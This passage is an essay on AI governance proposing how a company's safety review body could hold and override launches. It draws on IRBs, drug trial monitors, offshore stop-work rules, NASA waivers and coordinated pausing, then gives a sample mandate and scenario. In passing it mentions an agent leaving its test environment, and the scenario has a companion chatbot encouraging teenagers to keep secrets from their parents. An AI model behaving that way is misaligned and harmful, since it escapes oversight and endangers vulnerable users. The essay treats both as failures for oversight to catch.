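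Someone must be able to correct a mistaken review body, and for most companies that will be the board of directors. Requiring a two-thirds vote of the directors makes an override difficult but possible, and publishing the vote and the reasons makes it harder. Executives will object that publication helps competitors and attackers. The company can leave out technical details, but the public should at least learn that reviewers objected and who overruled them.

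The company can support all these rules with a technical lock, by setting its release system to require a digital key from the chair of the review body as well as one from the product team before any launch. An engineer with enough access could bypass the lock, but not by mistake, and it would be hard to claim afterwards that a small public experiment had not counted as a launch.

### A veto in medical research

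A hospital or university may not override a US institutional review board's refusal to approve a study. The board can also halt a study after it has started, under eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. The grounds are a breach of the board's requirements or "unexpected serious harm to subjects", as quoted in Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3*. The board must give its reasons and promptly inform the researcher, the institution and the federal agency.

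Researchers obey these boards. *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) examined audits from 107 Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities. Auditors found four studies without the required approval among about 9,900 checked between 2010 and 2012, and none in more than 33,000 checks over the next nine years. Researchers probably comply partly because the government can suspend an institution's federally funded research, as it did to several major universities around 2000.

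Whether the boards keep people safe is much less clear. Serious, unexpected harm related to the research fell from 1.19 to 0.37 events per 100 audited studies, but there was no comparison group without review. Tsan and Puglisi acknowledge that there is little or no evidence elsewhere that such review protects people effectively. The boards' record is therefore good evidence that a veto can hold, but it only weakly supports the claim that the people holding it make good decisions.

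An AI company has no research grant to lose if it ignores its reviewers. A medical study involves a limited number of people who have agreed to take part, and its researchers must follow a written plan. A chatbot may reach millions of people who agreed only to the terms of service, and its makers can't list in advance everything it will do.

### Advice that drug companies usually follow

In large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of independent experts looks at the results as they come in. *Questions and Answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (Teerenstra, 2025) presents the European Medicines Agency's position that the committee's advice does not bind the sponsor, usually the drug's maker. Only the sponsor can stop the trial, but it should document and justify any departure from the advice. American practice is the same on the main point, according to The National Law Review.

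Drug trial sponsors usually follow a monitoring committee's advice to stop, even when stopping is very expensive. On 2 December 2006 a monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, versus 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day, after spending about $800 million on the drug.

The committee had no formal power over Pfizer, but a sponsor that ignored such a warning would have to explain itself to regulators whose permission it needs to sell the drug. Many trials also involve a second body that can act. The protocol for *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, a cancer trial, requires the organisers to tell the ethics committee whenever they don't follow the monitoring committee's advice. In *Decision Aid to Technologically Enhance Shared decision making (DATES)*, the monitoring committee can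 only recommend suspending the trial, but the institutional review board can order a suspension.

AI companies could copy the European procedure for disagreements over stopping a clinical trial. While a monitoring committee considers whether to recommend stopping, the trial enrolls no new patients and outside experts join the discussion. If the committee and the sponsor's representatives still disagree, they meet senior people from the sponsor who have the power to decide and have not worked on the trial. An AI company could likewise accept no new users during the dispute and have someone other than the head of product settle it.

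The analogy with drug trials fails in two ways. First, a chatbot's maker can ignore advice more easily than a drug company can, because it needs no regulator's approval in the United States or Europe. Second, most AI launches have no comparison group. Pfizer could see 31 extra deaths because half the patients were not taking the drug. A company that releases a chatbot to everyone at once may never know which problems the chatbot caused. It could instead release the chatbot to a random half of the people who sign up and compare the two groups.

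### The right to stop work offshore

After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in 2010, the United States required offshore operators to let anyone on a rig stop dangerous work "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so at once. Work restarts only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

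Norwegian law gives a similar power to safety representatives, whom the workers elect. If work puts lives in immediate danger, a representative can halt it until a state inspector decides whether it may continue. The representative isn't liable for what the stoppage costs the company.

The right to stop may go unused when people most need it. BP and Transocean, the companies in charge on the Deepwater Horizon, already had stop-work policies, but federal investigators found that the crew's failure to stop after repeated warnings was one of the causes of the disaster. The workers had strong reason to stop because their own lives were at risk, but they misread the warnings and the job was behind schedule.

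An AI engineer is rarely in danger from the product and often can't see the harm. Stopping one drilling operation for an hour also costs much less than stopping a launch. The offshore rule fits internal testing better, where an engineer who sees an agent leaving its test environment could shut it down and explain afterwards. For launches, a company could let any one reviewer impose a short hold and require more support to extend it.

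### NASA's independent engineers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the damage. The investigation board found that the shuttle programme both set the schedule and decided which safety requirements it could waive. The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that alone could grant such waivers. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

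NASA set up a version of this authority, then reorganised it. At a review in June 2006, the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might come off again. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, for the same reason. The shuttle flew on 4 July and returned safely.

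The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. But everyone knew who had objected, who had decided and why. Scolese's objection didn't end his career, and he served as NASA's acting head in 2009. An AI company could achieve much the same by publishing any override and protecting the people who objected.

NASA's control over waivers would be harder for a company to copy, because NASA had decades of detailed engineering standards. AI developers are still working out what counts as an adequate safeguard, so their reviewers have fewer firm rules to defend. NASA also had no competitor about to launch its own shuttle.

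### Making a halt cheaper for the people who order it

A review body will face less pressure if fewer people lose money when it delays or stops a launch. Suppose the head of product will receive a $200,000 bonus if a chatbot launches by the end of March. If a review pushes the launch eight weeks past that deadline, she loses the whole bonus. The company could instead pay the bonus a year after the launch, whenever the launch happens, and reduce it if the chatbot seriously harms users. The same delay would then only make her wait eight more weeks. She would still get the money sooner by finishing sooner, though investors may worry that she'll work less urgently.

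Customer contracts can also allow for a halt. A contract can state that a safety hold of up to 90 days is not a breach, that the customer keeps the old version at the old price, and that either side may leave after 90 days. The supplier will have to offer something in return, perhaps a discount, but it may still gain because missing a promised date could cost much more.

Liability works only up to the value of a company's assets. Insurance raises that limit, but executives may be less careful when someone else pays the claims. An insurer can reduce this problem by making the company pay the first part of any loss and by refusing to cover a product launched over the reviewers' objection. A director considering an override would then know that the product would be uninsured. Such policies may be hard to buy because, since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative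 AI exclusions to general liability policies.

### Protecting staff who object

California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

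The protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who reports that a chatbot isolates teenagers from their parents would not be covered. New York's general whistleblower law covers more cases, including any activity that an employee reasonably believes breaks the law or seriously endangers public safety. In both states, an employee who loses the job may have to sue, which can take years.

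A company can add protection that works sooner. For a year after an employee objects in writing, only the independent directors could approve that person's dismissal, and they would have to see specific reasons first. Someone expecting to be fired for poor work might file an objection to delay it, but directors could decide a clear case in a few days. Under such a rule, someone other than management would have had to review the evidence before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, though the company could still have dismissed them if they did break its confidentiality rules.

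### Pausing together

If competitors stop at the same time, none of them loses customers to the others. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work. They study the danger together and agree on precautions, and each resumes once it has met the safety conditions.

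The paper describes four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model fails its tests, or be required to pause by law. Voluntary pauses need the least preparation but are the easiest to abandon. A law would bind everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that never wanted to take part.

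The middle two versions may be illegal. US competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to keep new products off the market looks very much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

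To reduce antitrust risk, each company can announce its own conditions for pausing without consulting the others, although a court might still look for a hidden agreement. Several companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Congress could also create a narrow antitrust exemption for pauses that an independent evaluator has called for, provided the companies don't discuss prices or customers. Without such limits, the largest developers could use a safety pause to slow down a new competitor.

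### A waiting period for every developer

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Reviewers would get this time without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous, and every developer covered by the law would face a similar delay.

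Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Fourteen days include only ten working days, half as many as an outside evaluator would get under the contract terms suggested earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

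Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't delay the launch. Anthropic promises only that "we will not apply that model" to research that improves future models. Under that wording, it could sell the model on the first day, and customers could use it for their own AI research. Anthropic has separately paused general releases, but it could end that pause and keep the wait. A law requiring such a wait would need to cover customers too, or a developer could get around it by buying access to a rival's newest model.

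In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the trial is far too short. He supposes that AI could pass beyond human control after six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then postpone that by 84 days, and the proposed law would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

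The value of a wait also depends on what people do during it. Anthropic reported that delaying its next training run had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Those fixes are a better sign of the delay's value than its length, although the number alone doesn't show how serious the problems were. If evaluators can't finish their tests in 14 days, Anthropic could end the wait when they finish instead of on a fixed date.

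### Objections to a strong review body

Reviewers who can only advise may speak freely, but some people fear that a veto would make them timid, because using it could cost the company $50 million a week and get them fired. This is the best reason to give reviewers several small powers instead of one large one. A reviewer who can suspend a launch for three days doesn't have to be certain, and can withdraw the hold without much embarrassment if the worry proves unfounded. Long terms and contracts paid in advance also help, but rules can't stop a board that is determined to remove reviewers, though they can make it do so openly.

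Outsiders know less about a product than the people who built it. Medical research boards deal with this by mixing experts and outsiders. Federal rules require at least five members, including one scientist, one person whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. An outsider can also ask for evidence without being able to produce it, and can notice without an engineering degree that a company tested a product for teenagers only on adults.

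*How to design an AI ethics board* warns that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a review body to do it. The company can require the product team to submit its own assessment first and have the reviewers record what the team missed.

Delay also keeps useful products from people who need them. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system, and worries more about slow approval of AI's medical uses than about missed risks there. A review body should therefore have deadlines. Drug trial committees can recommend ending a trial early if the treatment works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. An AI review body could have a similar duty to approve limited access for those who would benefit most while it holds the general release.

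### A one-page mandate

The following mandate is for a company with about 400 employees and seven directors, four of them independent. The company could be the maker of the companion chatbot.

1. **Members.** The review body has two employees and three outsiders, who serve single terms of four years. The independent directors appoint the first five. Members then choose their successors, whom the independent directors may reject.
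2. **Removal.** Five directors must vote to remove a member, and only for misconduct or repeated absence. If the company closes the body, it pays the outsiders' fees to the end of their terms.
3. **Resources.** The body has two full-time analysts and $1 million a year, paid in advance.
4. **Access.** Within one working day of asking, it receives any document, test result or unreleased version. Any employee may contact it directly.
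5. **Time.** It has 15 working days with the final version. The company announces no launch date before it certifies the product.
6. **Default.** Without a certificate, the company shall not launch. The release system requires the chair's key. Minor changes, as defined in writing, may go ahead after five working days of silence.
7. **Holds.** On new evidence, any member may suspend a certificate for 72 hours. Two written objections extend the hold until the company meets conditions that the body sets within five working days.
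8. **Override.** Five directors, including three independent ones, may override a hold after hearing the objectors. The company publishes the vote and reasons before launching.
9. **Reduced version.** With every major product, the company submits a version without its riskiest feature.
10. **Protection.** No bonus depends on a launch date. For a year after an employee objects in writing, only the independent directors may approve that person's dismissal.
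11. **Changes.** The company publishes any change to this mandate 90 days before it takes effect. Changes do not apply to products already under review.

The directors could still repeal the mandate, but the company can make repeal more expensive by copying the mandate into its contracts with the three outsiders. Article 9 is unusual but may save the company the most money, because it leaves the company with something else to sell on launch day if reviewers find a fault in the riskiest feature.

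### An objection two days before launch

Suppose the repaired chatbot passes its 5,000 test conversations in April 2027. The review body certifies it, along with a reduced version without memory, and the company announces a launch for 10 a.m. on Thursday 29 April.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | A customer support worker sends the reviewers 60 conversations she held with the chatbot in Spanish. It encouraged secrecy from parents in three. All 5,000 certified conversations were in English. |
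| 10:45 | One reviewer suspends the certificate until 10:45 on Friday. The release system locks. |
| 11:30 | The chair tells the chief executive and the head of product. The company stops advertising the date and warns its partners. |
| 14:00 | The analysts start 1,000 test conversations in Spanish and 1,000 that switch between Spanish and English. They also start 5,000 in Spanish with the reduced version. |
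| 17:00 | The head of product offers to turn off the memory in accounts set to Spanish. |
| Wednesday, 08:00 | The full version has encouraged secrecy in 34 of the Spanish conversations and 12 of the mixed ones. |
| 10:00 | The reviewers write down their views separately. Four object to the full version. Three also reject the head of product's offer, because teenagers with English accounts may write in Spanish. |
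| 14:00 | The chief executive asks the directors to override the hold. |
| 18:00 | The directors meet by video and hear two of the objectors. Three vote to override, two fewer than the mandate requires. |
| 20:00 | The reduced version finishes its test with one bad reply in 5,000. |
| 21:00 | One reviewer objects that the analysts graded the answers in a hurry. The other four are satisfied, so the reduced version keeps its certificate. |
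| Thursday, 10:00 | The chatbot launches without memory. |

The company keeps its launch date but loses some subscribers who wanted the memory feature. Engineers will need several weeks to repair the Spanish version. If Tuesday's overnight test had found nothing, the reviewer could have lifted the hold on Wednesday morning and the full version would have launched on time.

The override might have passed if the vote had been private. As it was, any director who wanted to launch would have had to sign a public statement that the chatbot encouraged secrecy in 3.4% of Spanish conversations with simulated teenagers. Two more votes would have been enough to launch, and then only the New York attorney general could still have asked a court to stop the launch in New York.

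The mandate also depended on luck, because nobody had asked the support worker to test the chatbot and the reviewers had overlooked Spanish when they approved the test. The reviewers can now make a successful Spanish test a condition for lifting the hold. They can't add a Spanish requirement to this product's trigger clause, because the clause bars changes once testing has begun, but they can write one into the clause for the next product.
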